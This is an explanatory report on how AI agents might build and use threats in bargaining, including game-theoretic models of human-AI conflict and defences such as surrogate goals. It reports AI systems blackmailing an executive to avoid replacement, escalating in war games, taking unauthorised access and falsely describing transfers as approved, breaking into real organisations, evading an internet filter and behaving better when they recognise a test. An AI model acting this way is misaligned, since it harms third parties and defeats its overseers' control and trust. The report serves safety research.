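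Suppose people and an AI system dispute control of the cluster, which is worth 100 units a week for ten weeks. Each side would lose 50 units by fighting, and the winner would control the cluster for the remaining weeks. People have an even chance of winning now, but only a 10 percent chance from the second week on. If they fight now, they can expect 450 units (half of 1,000, minus 50). If they wait, the AI can give them at most 100 units in the first week. After that, it has no reason to offer more than the 40 units they could expect from fighting (10 percent of 900, minus 50). Waiting therefore gets them at most 140 units, so they fight.

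An even split for all ten weeks would give each side 500, which both would prefer to a war. The AI could promise this, but it would have reason to break the promise once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects to be attacked. He adds that the rising side may do well to limit its own growth, if it can do so reliably, because that could prevent the attack.

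Some disputes between people and AI would be about power itself. If people persuade an AI to accept an off-switch, the AI becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and if they let it improve itself, people become the weaker side. Goldstein thinks this makes compromise unusually difficult, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Both sides would do better if both held back, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. Human enemies have often settled on obvious limits that apply equally to both, such as a river or a ban on gas. AI systems might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return for their own, and Goldstein thinks there may be "no AI hostages". This seems the weakest of his three arguments. Fearon thinks that when coordination is the only problem, two sides that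 can talk should easily solve it. People and AI could also talk, though they would have to work out which losses counted as equal.

Goldstein suggests remedies for each problem. People could measure AI capabilities better and run war games, limit how fast capabilities grow, and expand trade with AI systems or give them a place in democratic institutions. To make limits easier to agree on, he revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which might name, for each human city, a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI destroyed that city. But this would make peace depend on both sides having something to lose, and an AI with copies in many clusters would lose much less if one cluster were destroyed than people would if a city were.

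### What a peaceful settlement might contain

Some supporters of rapid AI development think that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. It would lose something in a war, and a strong AI could remove doubts about its strength with a demonstration. Land, energy and computing power can be divided, and the two sides could enforce a deal with a device that destroyed some of the AI's resources if it cheated. On this view, people and AI would be in a better position to bargain than many states that have gone to war.

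Critics reply that even if this is right, people might not like the terms, because the less an AI would lose in a war, the less it has to offer to avoid one. In Fearon's model, suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, and the AI would win a war 99 percent of the time but lose 1 unit by fighting, whatever the outcome. It could expect 98 by fighting, so people could get at most 2 from a settlement. If the AI would lose 20 units by fighting, people could get up to 21.

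People would therefore have their own reason to build threat capacity, since they could get better terms if they were able to destroy things the AI needs. It isn't clear that they could destroy enough. An AI able to defeat humanity would probably have spread its copies too widely for people to switch them all off, and it might lose less even to nuclear weapons than it would gain by keeping for itself the resources that people live on.

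How bad it would be to get 2 units out of 100 depends on what the units are. If AI made the economy vastly larger, a small share might leave everyone richer than today. But people need food and land from the start, and farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land. An AI trying to grow as fast as possible would get the most value from those resources in the early years, when people would also find it hardest to give them up.

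The settlement might not last either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that deals hold when each side knows that the other could destroy it, as with two nuclear powers. They expect an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself to keep a bargain only until it could win without one. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, which competes with a native species for the same place in nature, rather than a predator, which needs its prey to survive. The comparison fits best if AI can do everything people do. As long as AI depends on people to build and repair its machines, a war would harm it beyond the damage from the fighting, because it would also disrupt that work.

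## How AI systems behave in simulated conflicts, tests and real incidents

An AI system might be able to work out what a threat is worth and still never think of building the capacity to make one, so the theory needs checking against real systems. Researchers have seen AI models use leverage they happened to find, build up arms and make threats when playing the leader of a country, and take resources that nobody had offered them. Direct evidence would be an agent spending resources on the means to do harm because it expected to negotiate, but no published experiment seems to have given a model the chance to do that. The AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 appear to have had reasons other than bargaining.

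### Leverage found in an inbox

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic tested 16 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a fictional company. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with another system and was hiding an affair from his wife. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company and the new system had adopted a global outlook.

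Most models blackmailed Kyle. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. The rate was much lower for GPT-4o, at 15 percent, and Qwen3-235B, at 9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed him only after a small addition to the prompt, and then in 12 percent of runs. Some models also misbehaved when they faced only replacement or only a conflict of goals, but none did when they faced neither.

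This is a threat in the full sense, with a demand and a loss for the target if he refuses. Alex also had very little to lose by carrying it out, since an agent about to be wiped has no later dealings to spoil. But the compromising email was already in an inbox Alex was assigned to read, so the cost of the capacity, k, was zero. The test shows that many models of that generation would use a capacity to threaten that they already had, but not that they would spend 5 units to get one.

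In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a simulated email program and wrote out its options before acting. It could accept its replacement, threaten Kyle, tell his wife, tell the whole staff, or ask to talk with him. It noted that a threat might backfire and would leave evidence, then sent a veiled threat with a seven-minute deadline. A model can evidently work out the value of leverage when an occasion arises, and the idea that leverage is a conditional goal requires only this ability.

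The percentages are high partly because Anthropic designed the tests to rule out alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody above him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical means when these were available. The 96 percent is therefore the rate at which a model chose blackmail when nothing else seemed likely to work. When it published the tests, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation.

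### Models cast as heads of state

An earlier experiment comes closest to showing AI systems arming by choice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run rival countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2, and could make trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences.

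Most of the models escalated even in scenarios that began without a conflict. They tended to enter arms races that increased their military and nuclear forces, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But a state may arm to defend itself, to conquer or to get better terms, and an arms race looks the same in all three cases. The models also played military and foreign-policy officials, who buy weapons in many of the texts that language models learn from.

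Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The leader who chose the more aggressive action gained territory.

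People often quote the study as having found nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but Payne reports that number for two different things. In 95 percent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, which could mean only announcing that they were considering it. Payne also writes that 95 percent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". That figure counts any game in which at least one side reached 450 on a scale that the models could not see. On that scale, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

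Two actions above 450, at 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy the other side's cities, so a game could enter the count without anyone firing a weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a weapon. To imitate accidents, the simulation also raised some actions by one to three steps at random, which happened at least once in 86 percent of games. The paper's figures for all-out war include accidents, so the 95 percent figure probably does too. All-out war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

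The threats are more relevant to leverage than the strikes. Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". After 77 of them (27 percent), the opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with about the same success rate.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the nuclear power but lost all four of its games against other models, because its opponents learned that it would hold back. When the scenario set a deadline, it used actions of 450 or more in every game and won six out of eight. This fits the theory that leverage depends on the target's belief that the threatener will act. A record of restraint can also badly mislead the target. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

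When two copies of the same model played each other, believing each other's threats did not always prevent escalation, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible but reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond signals.

Several features of the game make it a poor guide to bargaining. Any territory one side gained came from the other, so there was no surplus to divide and no deal that both would prefer to a fight. Backing down meant losing ground, which may explain why threats rarely succeeded and why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Some briefings also pushed the models towards violence. According to one, success required decisive nuclear action before the enemy could finish preparing.

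Most importantly, the models in Payne's experiment could not build anything. One country began with 1,944 warheads and the other with 347, and fighting could only reduce their forces. The experiment therefore concerns how models use a capacity they were given.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested models in a game with almost no story. In each round, two agents choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

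| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars with only one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 48% |
| Three agents | 81% | 22% |
| Two agents who know there are 10 rounds | 100% | 35% |
| Two agents who can post public messages | 42.5% | 79% |

Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 started in the first round, before the agents had learned anything about each other. When the agents knew how many rounds the game would last, many reasoned backwards from the last round, when an attack can't be punished later, and concluded that they should attack at once. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or when it could send messages, but all 20 of its games with a known length ended in war. An agent that seems peaceful in open-ended weekly talks might therefore behave very differently in the last week of a contract.

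Non-binding messages between agents reduced the number of wars. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one round ahead, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. But most of the remaining wars were attacks on an agent that was holding back, so non-binding promises also left the trusting side exposed.

Chupilkin warns against reading the results as a forecast of what states would do. They are also weak evidence about threats. Agents that could post messages were free to make demands or threats, but the other side had nothing to concede except its own chance to attack, and any attack ended the game. The broader finding is that models differ greatly in their readiness to strike first. The share of games that ended in war ranged from 32.5 percent for Sonnet to 96 percent for GPT-5.

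### Resources nobody offered

An AI agent doing office work has no enemy to arm against, so it is easier to see what it takes without being told to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a team lacks the credits to keep its cloud service at full speed, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the agent can run a job under somebody else's privileged account or disable the controls that are about to shut down its machine.

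Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times per version. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure was blocked, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 runs if it helped with the task and in only 1 if it did not.

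Models that leave useless access alone, even when allowed to take it, would also leave the password alone unless they saw a use for it. In the cluster case, the password is useful only as leverage in the coming talks, so a model would have to think ahead to the negotiation to see a reason to take it.

The models seldom took shortcuts because of a misunderstanding. Of the 83 cases in which the record clearly showed a model taking a shortcut to complete its task, the model had tried the official route first in 74 and had opened the relevant rules in 69. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall. Some models that took shortcuts then gave false accounts, such as describing an unauthorised transfer as approved.

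Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users' interests. The harm to the team that lost its credits was a side effect. That team was not a bargaining target, because the agent did not ask it for anything, and the tasks had no other agents to negotiate with.

A more serious case comes from AISI, the British institute whose hacking tests came up earlier. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. An agent that did this in reality would gain access to organisations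 it had no dealings with, and could threaten them later even if it had attacked them only to finish a task.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

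METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers, and that they went to Hugging Face for that information. Their cooperation is still relevant to threats because hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions, and the same ability would let a group of copies build a shared reputation for carrying out threats.

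The timing also counts against the idea that the agents were seeking leverage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had not come forward, so nobody could have conceded anything to them.

Other intrusions that year seem to have had similar causes. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The most likely explanation is that the models were pursuing the goals of the tests and could reach real organisations. In September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported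 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

None of these accounts describes a demand or a threat, which is fairly good evidence that the agents were not extorting anyone, since a victim would notice a demand. It is much weaker evidence that no agent was keeping access in reserve, because a victim would not notice a hidden password. METR also had to infer the agents' motive from what they did and wrote, which may not fully explain why they acted.

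### Role-play and recognised tests

A model that plays a president or an office assistant facing shutdown may be acting out the role the situation suggests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one country can destroy another with nuclear weapons and face no retaliation. When the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part.

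Behaviour in war games may be weak evidence of what a model would do if it believed the weapons were real. Another possibility is that anyone who wants a model's help with real weapons can get it by calling the task a game. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, but on both, the rate of escalation depends on the framing as well as the model.

Tests may understate misbehaviour if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. In *Instrumental Choices*, 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed a model suspecting a test, and in ten of those the model kept to the rules. Models may have suspected a test in other transcripts without writing it down.

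Unclear instructions can also produce behaviour that looks like ambition. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates. Later analysis traced much of this to ambiguity about whether the model should finish its task or allow the shutdown. Their own benchmark tries to avoid this problem, but its counts are low as a result. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, so other tasks could have given a very different total.

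Payne's 21 games are too few to establish most of the differences between models. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so it is hard to separate a deadline's effect on GPT-5.2 from that of the accompanying story. New models also replace old ones quickly. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Training may have improved, but the two results can't be compared directly because the second test was less extreme and did not offer blackmail as an option.

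### Building harm in order to bargain

An agent that buys the password as leverage has to foresee the negotiation, work out what the other side would hate to lose, and expect them to give in. Experiments on negotiation without threats test some of these abilities separately.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested language models as buyers and sellers, giving some a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, and others a poor alternative or little time. The models mostly did not adjust to these conditions. Sellers in a weak position still opened at extremely high prices, such as the $235,000 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models asked, and models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak.

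In the terms of the cluster case, these models had a threat sensitivity λ close to zero, compared with about 0.5 for the people in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment. Agent 1 would gain nothing by showing its password to such a counterpart. If Agent 1 made as little use of its own advantages as these models did, it probably wouldn't try to get a password.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds a similar gap. Its agents could usually say what the other side wanted, but they did not use that knowledge to trade concessions over several turns. The outcome depended more on their opening offers and a general habit of accommodation. Preparing a threat before the talks begin would take more planning than trading concessions.

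But AI systems' weakness at strategy may be temporary. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models negotiated how to divide items, agree a treaty and spend a shared budget. More capable models created more total value and took more of it from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of existing models. Differences in ability mattered less in the treaty game, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its terms.

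These stronger models gained their advantage by negotiating well, in games that didn't require them to hurt anybody. The result still matters for threats because it shows that stronger models are better at turning an advantage into favorable terms. The models Payne tested also planned around their reputations, which the models in the simpler price negotiations hardly did. An agent could therefore recognize the value of a password well before anyone has tested whether it would buy one.

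Such a test would not be hard to run. Two agents could negotiate over the 100 units, and one could first spend 5 units on a password whose only effect would be to make the other agent lose 40 units and the buyer lose 10 if the talks failed. The instructions would describe what the password does without suggesting a threat. In a second version, the agents would receive a fixed schedule with no talks, so the password would be worthless. In a third, they would negotiate, but the password would cost 20 units, more than the 15 it could gain the buyer under the split-the-surplus rule. If a model bought the password only in the first version, it would be hard to explain the purchase as role-play or a habit of collecting access.

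## Designing agents that gain less from threats

In the cluster case, agent 1 buys the password because agent 2's company has servers to lose and because agent 1 always prefers 60 units to 50. The company that owns agent 2 can change what is worth threatening, and whoever builds agent 1 can change how strongly it prefers the extra units or what it will do to get them.

### A harmless target

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent's principal values. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice makes herself care very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if Alice refuses to pay and he makes it, nobody gets hurt.

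Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the threat game described earlier, in which a target that gives in loses 5 and one that refuses loses 10. The target sends an agent that treats a threat to the surrogate goal like a threat to the real one. The threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, compared with 2 for the real one.

| | Target's principal | Target's agent | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
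| Agent gives in to either threat | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Agent refuses, threatener harms the real goal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Agent refuses, threatener harms the surrogate goal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

Threatening the surrogate goal leaves the threatener slightly better off if the agent refuses and no worse off if it gives in. If the agent refuses one threat in five, a surrogate goal reduces the principal's average loss from 6 to 4 and raises the threatener's average gain from 3.6 to 3.62.

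The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that fail, but the principal still loses whenever its agent gives in. A threatener who would have spent up to 3.6 on acquiring the means to threaten would now spend up to 3.62. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't stop an extortionist from taking resources or using them to become more powerful.

However, the threatener may need different means to make a surrogate threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses burning money as the surrogate threat. Agent 2 could take agent 1's threat to burn 10 units of its own money as seriously as a threat of shutdown, which would also cost agent 1 10 units to carry out. Agent 1 could then demand 65 units without buying a password and keep all 65, instead of the 60 it keeps after buying one.

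Agent 1 no longer has a reason to break into the servers, but extortion has become easier, because an agent that could never have broken in can now make the same demand. Agent 2 could respond only to agents that have a working password, but then agent 1 would again have a reason to get one.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as they were. Making them more attractive would invite more threats, while making them less attractive may lead threateners to punish the agent for adopting the goal by harming something it really values. A surrogate goal that meets this standard therefore leaves the reward for building threat capacity about the same.

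### Why a threatener might ignore it

Once agent 2 has a surrogate goal, its company loses nothing when agent 2 refuses a surrogate threat, so the company would like agent 2 to refuse every time. But if agent 1 suspects that agent 2 will refuse, it will go back to threatening the servers. The surrogate goal works only if agent 2 would give in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to threats against the servers, and agent 1 knows this.

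Once agent 2 has a surrogate goal, it also has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or giving an AI system the goal from the start. If agent 1 wrongly thinks the goal is a bluff, it will threaten the servers, and the company will be no worse off than without the goal.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes another obstacle, which is that each side may not know exactly how attractive the other finds each threat. Agent 2's company might set the surrogate threat at 10 units because it thinks agent 1 would lose that much in legal trouble from a shutdown. If agent 1 privately expects to lose only 4, it will prefer to threaten the servers.

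A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to make the threat as big as possible. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If Alice minded larger spheres more, Bob could raise the stakes by making the sphere bigger, without adding a death threat.

An agent that cares about its surrogate goal might want to protect that goal with another surrogate. Clifton points out that each new goal has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so a long chain could leave the agent far worse off than a single surrogate goal would. To avoid this, the agent would have to commit itself to stopping after the first.

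### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model works for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

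The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. A third method used three separate steps. The model first decided whether it faced a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as the ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. Leaving out that information matters because a model that knew nobody would really be harmed might be less inclined to give in.

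Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also wanted the model to ignore burning money when nobody was making a threat, so they tested 1,216 situations such as a fire in a house with cash inside. In these situations, the three-step method changed the models' decisions by 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 percent.

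Some models needed correcting before the experiment could start. A few seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. An agent 1 facing a model like that could get its 65 units with a pointless threat, without building any capacity to threaten.

The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. Nobody played the threatener. The experiments therefore suggest that a developer could build the target's half of the arrangement, but they did not test whether a threatener would believe in it and switch.

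### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which such a change lets both sides avoid arming. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or yield it. An army can invade an unarmed neighbour, so both countries raise one and then face these payoffs.

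| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same except that two competing demands would be harmless and give each country 1. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and can't predict what the commissions will do. The parliaments could instruct them not to raise armies, but to treat two competing demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same choices as before, so the parliaments can expect them to make the same decisions. Wherever there would have been a war, each country would get 1 instead of −3.

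If each commission demands the desert one time in four, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can see that they can't lose even without knowing these figures. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.

In the cluster case, the companies could agree to instruct their agents not to get passwords, and to treat the other agent burning 10 units as they would treat a shutdown. Each agent would still negotiate 50 units, but would keep all 50 instead of 45 because it would spend nothing on arming. If the negotiation failed, each would lose only the 10 units it burned, instead of 50. This works provided that each company can check that the other has kept to the agreement.

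This approach doesn't remove the advantage of being the stronger side. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which is developing a research agenda on these methods, sees it as a benefit that they can preserve each party's bargaining power. Both sides make the same demands as before, so the change by itself doesn't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit. But an agent that expected such an agreement would still want better hacking skills than its counterpart.

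Making conflict less harmful can also encourage agents to demand more. Suppose two agents are dividing 100. Each demands 65 and has committed to shutting down the other's servers if refused, so each would lose 50. Under *renegotiation*, they would replace that outcome with one that is better for both. The version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) guarantees each agent at least the 35 it would have got by giving in. But if demanding 65 can never leave an agent worse off than giving in, agents have much less reason to ask for only 50.

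The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent could respond by renegotiating only with counterparts whose demands are no higher than they would have been without the agreement. A counterpart would then have to be able to prove what it would have demanded had there been no agreement.

Newer versions let the parties trade with outsiders. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a game of Chicken in which a crash costs the two drivers 18 units together and every other outcome brings them 6. Before playing, the drivers sell an investor a contract that pays the investor 24 if both choose to drive on. They also agree that in that case they will take an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing. After paying the investor, they are 18 down, as they would have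 been after a crash.

The drivers fear that result as much as they feared the crash, so they should drive as carefully as before. If each drives on one time in six, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth two thirds of a unit. The drivers get that money in advance, and nobody is hurt. They must not learn the sale price until the game is over, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a crash is.

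Most of these methods have more than one version, and the parties may disagree about which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose an improvement, because they let one side gain at the other's expense.

### Agents that can be satisfied

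An agent satisfied with 50 units would gain nothing by being the only one with a password, since it values 60 no more than 50. The table repeats the payoffs from the original building decision, with everything above 50 counted as 50.

| | Agent 2 does not build | Agent 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does not build | 50, 50 | 35, 50 |
| Agent 1 builds | 50, 35 | 45, 45 |

Agent 1 no longer has a reason to build if it is sure that agent 2 won't. But the slightest suspicion that agent 2 might build is enough to make agent 1 buy the password. If agent 2 does build, agent 1 gets 45 by building too and only 35 otherwise. If agent 2 stays unarmed, agent 1 loses nothing it values by building, because the 5 units come out of a gain it doesn't care about.

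A small penalty for building changes this. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that agent 2 will discover the password and end the partnership, leaving agent 1 with nothing. Then an agent satisfied with 50 units builds only if it thinks the chance that agent 2 is arming is more than about one in ten. An agent that always wants more would build anyway, because a 98 percent chance of 60 is worth 58.8 units on average, still more than 50. Limiting an agent's goals makes it easier to deter, as long as it has some reason to trust its counterpart.

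Both agents also have to be able to reach the limit at the same time. If each were satisfied only with 55 units, they would need 110 in total, and each could gain by getting a password. If the limit were very low, such as 30, an agent would accept a demand for 70 even from a counterpart with no password, and its company would lose 20 units.

Designers can make an agent gain less from threats by giving it a reward that stops rising at some level. This is simple for an agent that makes a delivery, but harder for one that negotiates, because its company usually wants more. The company might also undo the limit by giving the agent a new target every week.

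### Risk-averse and short-sighted agents

A risk-averse agent is less willing to take a password that agent 2 might discover. Suppose agent 1 would keep 60 units if it took the password and the password stayed secret, nothing if agent 2 found it, and 50 for sure if it didn't take the password. An agent that maximizes its expected units would take the password if the chance of discovery were below one in six. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its units, a standard way to model risk aversion, would take it only if the chance were below about 9 percent.

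Risk aversion also makes the target of a threat more likely to give in. Suppose agent 2's company has 40 units in reserve, and a shutdown would leave it with nothing. If it gives in to the demand for 65, it ends up with 75 units, including the reserve. If it refuses and agent 1 backs down, it ends up with 90. A company that maximizes its average outcome should give in if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 17 percent. A risk-averse one should give in at about 9 percent. Building every agent to be risk-averse would therefore discourage risky threats but make the remaining ones more effective.

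A short horizon also has mixed effects. An agent that cared only about this week's negotiation would not take a password that would need several weeks to be worth the trouble. It would also have no reason to build a reputation by carrying out threats, so its targets would have less reason to believe it.

But an agent that doesn't care about next week doesn't fear losing its partner either. In Chupilkin's game, the Claude Sonnet model stayed peaceful when the game's length was unknown but went to war in every game with a known end. The agent's company will also still be there next week, and it could have the agent write down the password for the next agent.

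### Training agents not to threaten

A developer could instead train agent 1 not to threaten people or collect the means of harming them, even when doing so would get it better terms. Developers already publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to accumulate credentials or other resources as an end in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) asks the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways.

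Agent 1 would keep the password to get the hours its company asked for, though, not as an end in itself, so a rule aimed at this case would have to cover access that an agent keeps for use in a negotiation. DiGiovanni suggests putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into such a document and letting others audit it. The document could then also serve as a commitment that the agent's counterparts can see.

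The tests described earlier don't show that restraint carries over from one kind of task to another. GPT-5.5 took no forbidden shortcuts on the office tasks, but its successor GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, carried out unrequested attacks in nearly a third of simulated runs.

A rule against threats also has to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining, which Baumann considers quite difficult even for a system built to detect threats. Training that is too broad could stop agent 1 from mentioning its standby contract, which hurts nobody and would bring its company 10 units. Training that is too narrow could stop agent 1 from mentioning the password but still let it leave a harmless file on agent 2's servers for agent 2 to find.

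Some safety rules could block other safeguards. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. This is sensible protection against misalignment, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency if it couldn't reach a human. The Center suggests an exception for that case.

### Easy targets and competing developers

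An agent that will not arm can still be hard to threaten if it protects itself. With the recovery system from earlier, agent 2 keeps 46 units in a single negotiation, slightly more than the 45 it would keep if both agents had armed. Over ten weeks, agent 1 would buy the password despite the recovery system, and agent 2 would keep 466 units, compared with 495 if both had armed. If attackers could cheaply get around the recovery system, agent 2 would keep only about 350.

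A developer deciding whether to train its agents for restraint has to consider whose agents they will negotiate with. When both agents come from that developer, restraint gives each customer 50 units instead of 45. When the other agent comes from a rival, the customer gets 10 units less with restraint, whether or not the rival's agent is armed. Restraint is therefore better for the developer's customers on average if more than two thirds of their negotiations are with one another.

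Even then, each customer would do better to switch to a rival whose agents arm, since the customer would keep 60 instead of 50 when bargaining with restrained agents. A developer that sells to most of the market could lose its customers this way, unless they feared legal trouble or their partners refused to deal with armed agents.

Surrogate goals are easier to adopt in a competitive market. A company that gives its agent one protects its own servers even if no other company does, and threateners lose nothing by going along with it.

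## Limiting the assets and standing capabilities that agents hold

Training and surrogate goals affect what an agent does with a password once it has one. A company can also try to stop its agent from getting a password, or from keeping one after the job that required it. It can do the same with other possible sources of leverage, such as money, computing capacity, copies of the agent and control of systems that other people depend on.

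### Five things to withhold

| What the agent holds | Possible limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Access expires when the task ends | An agent that can break in again |
| Money | Spending caps, human approval of large transfers | Attacks that cost less than the cap |
| Computing capacity | Machines shut down when the task ends | Programs the agent has left elsewhere |
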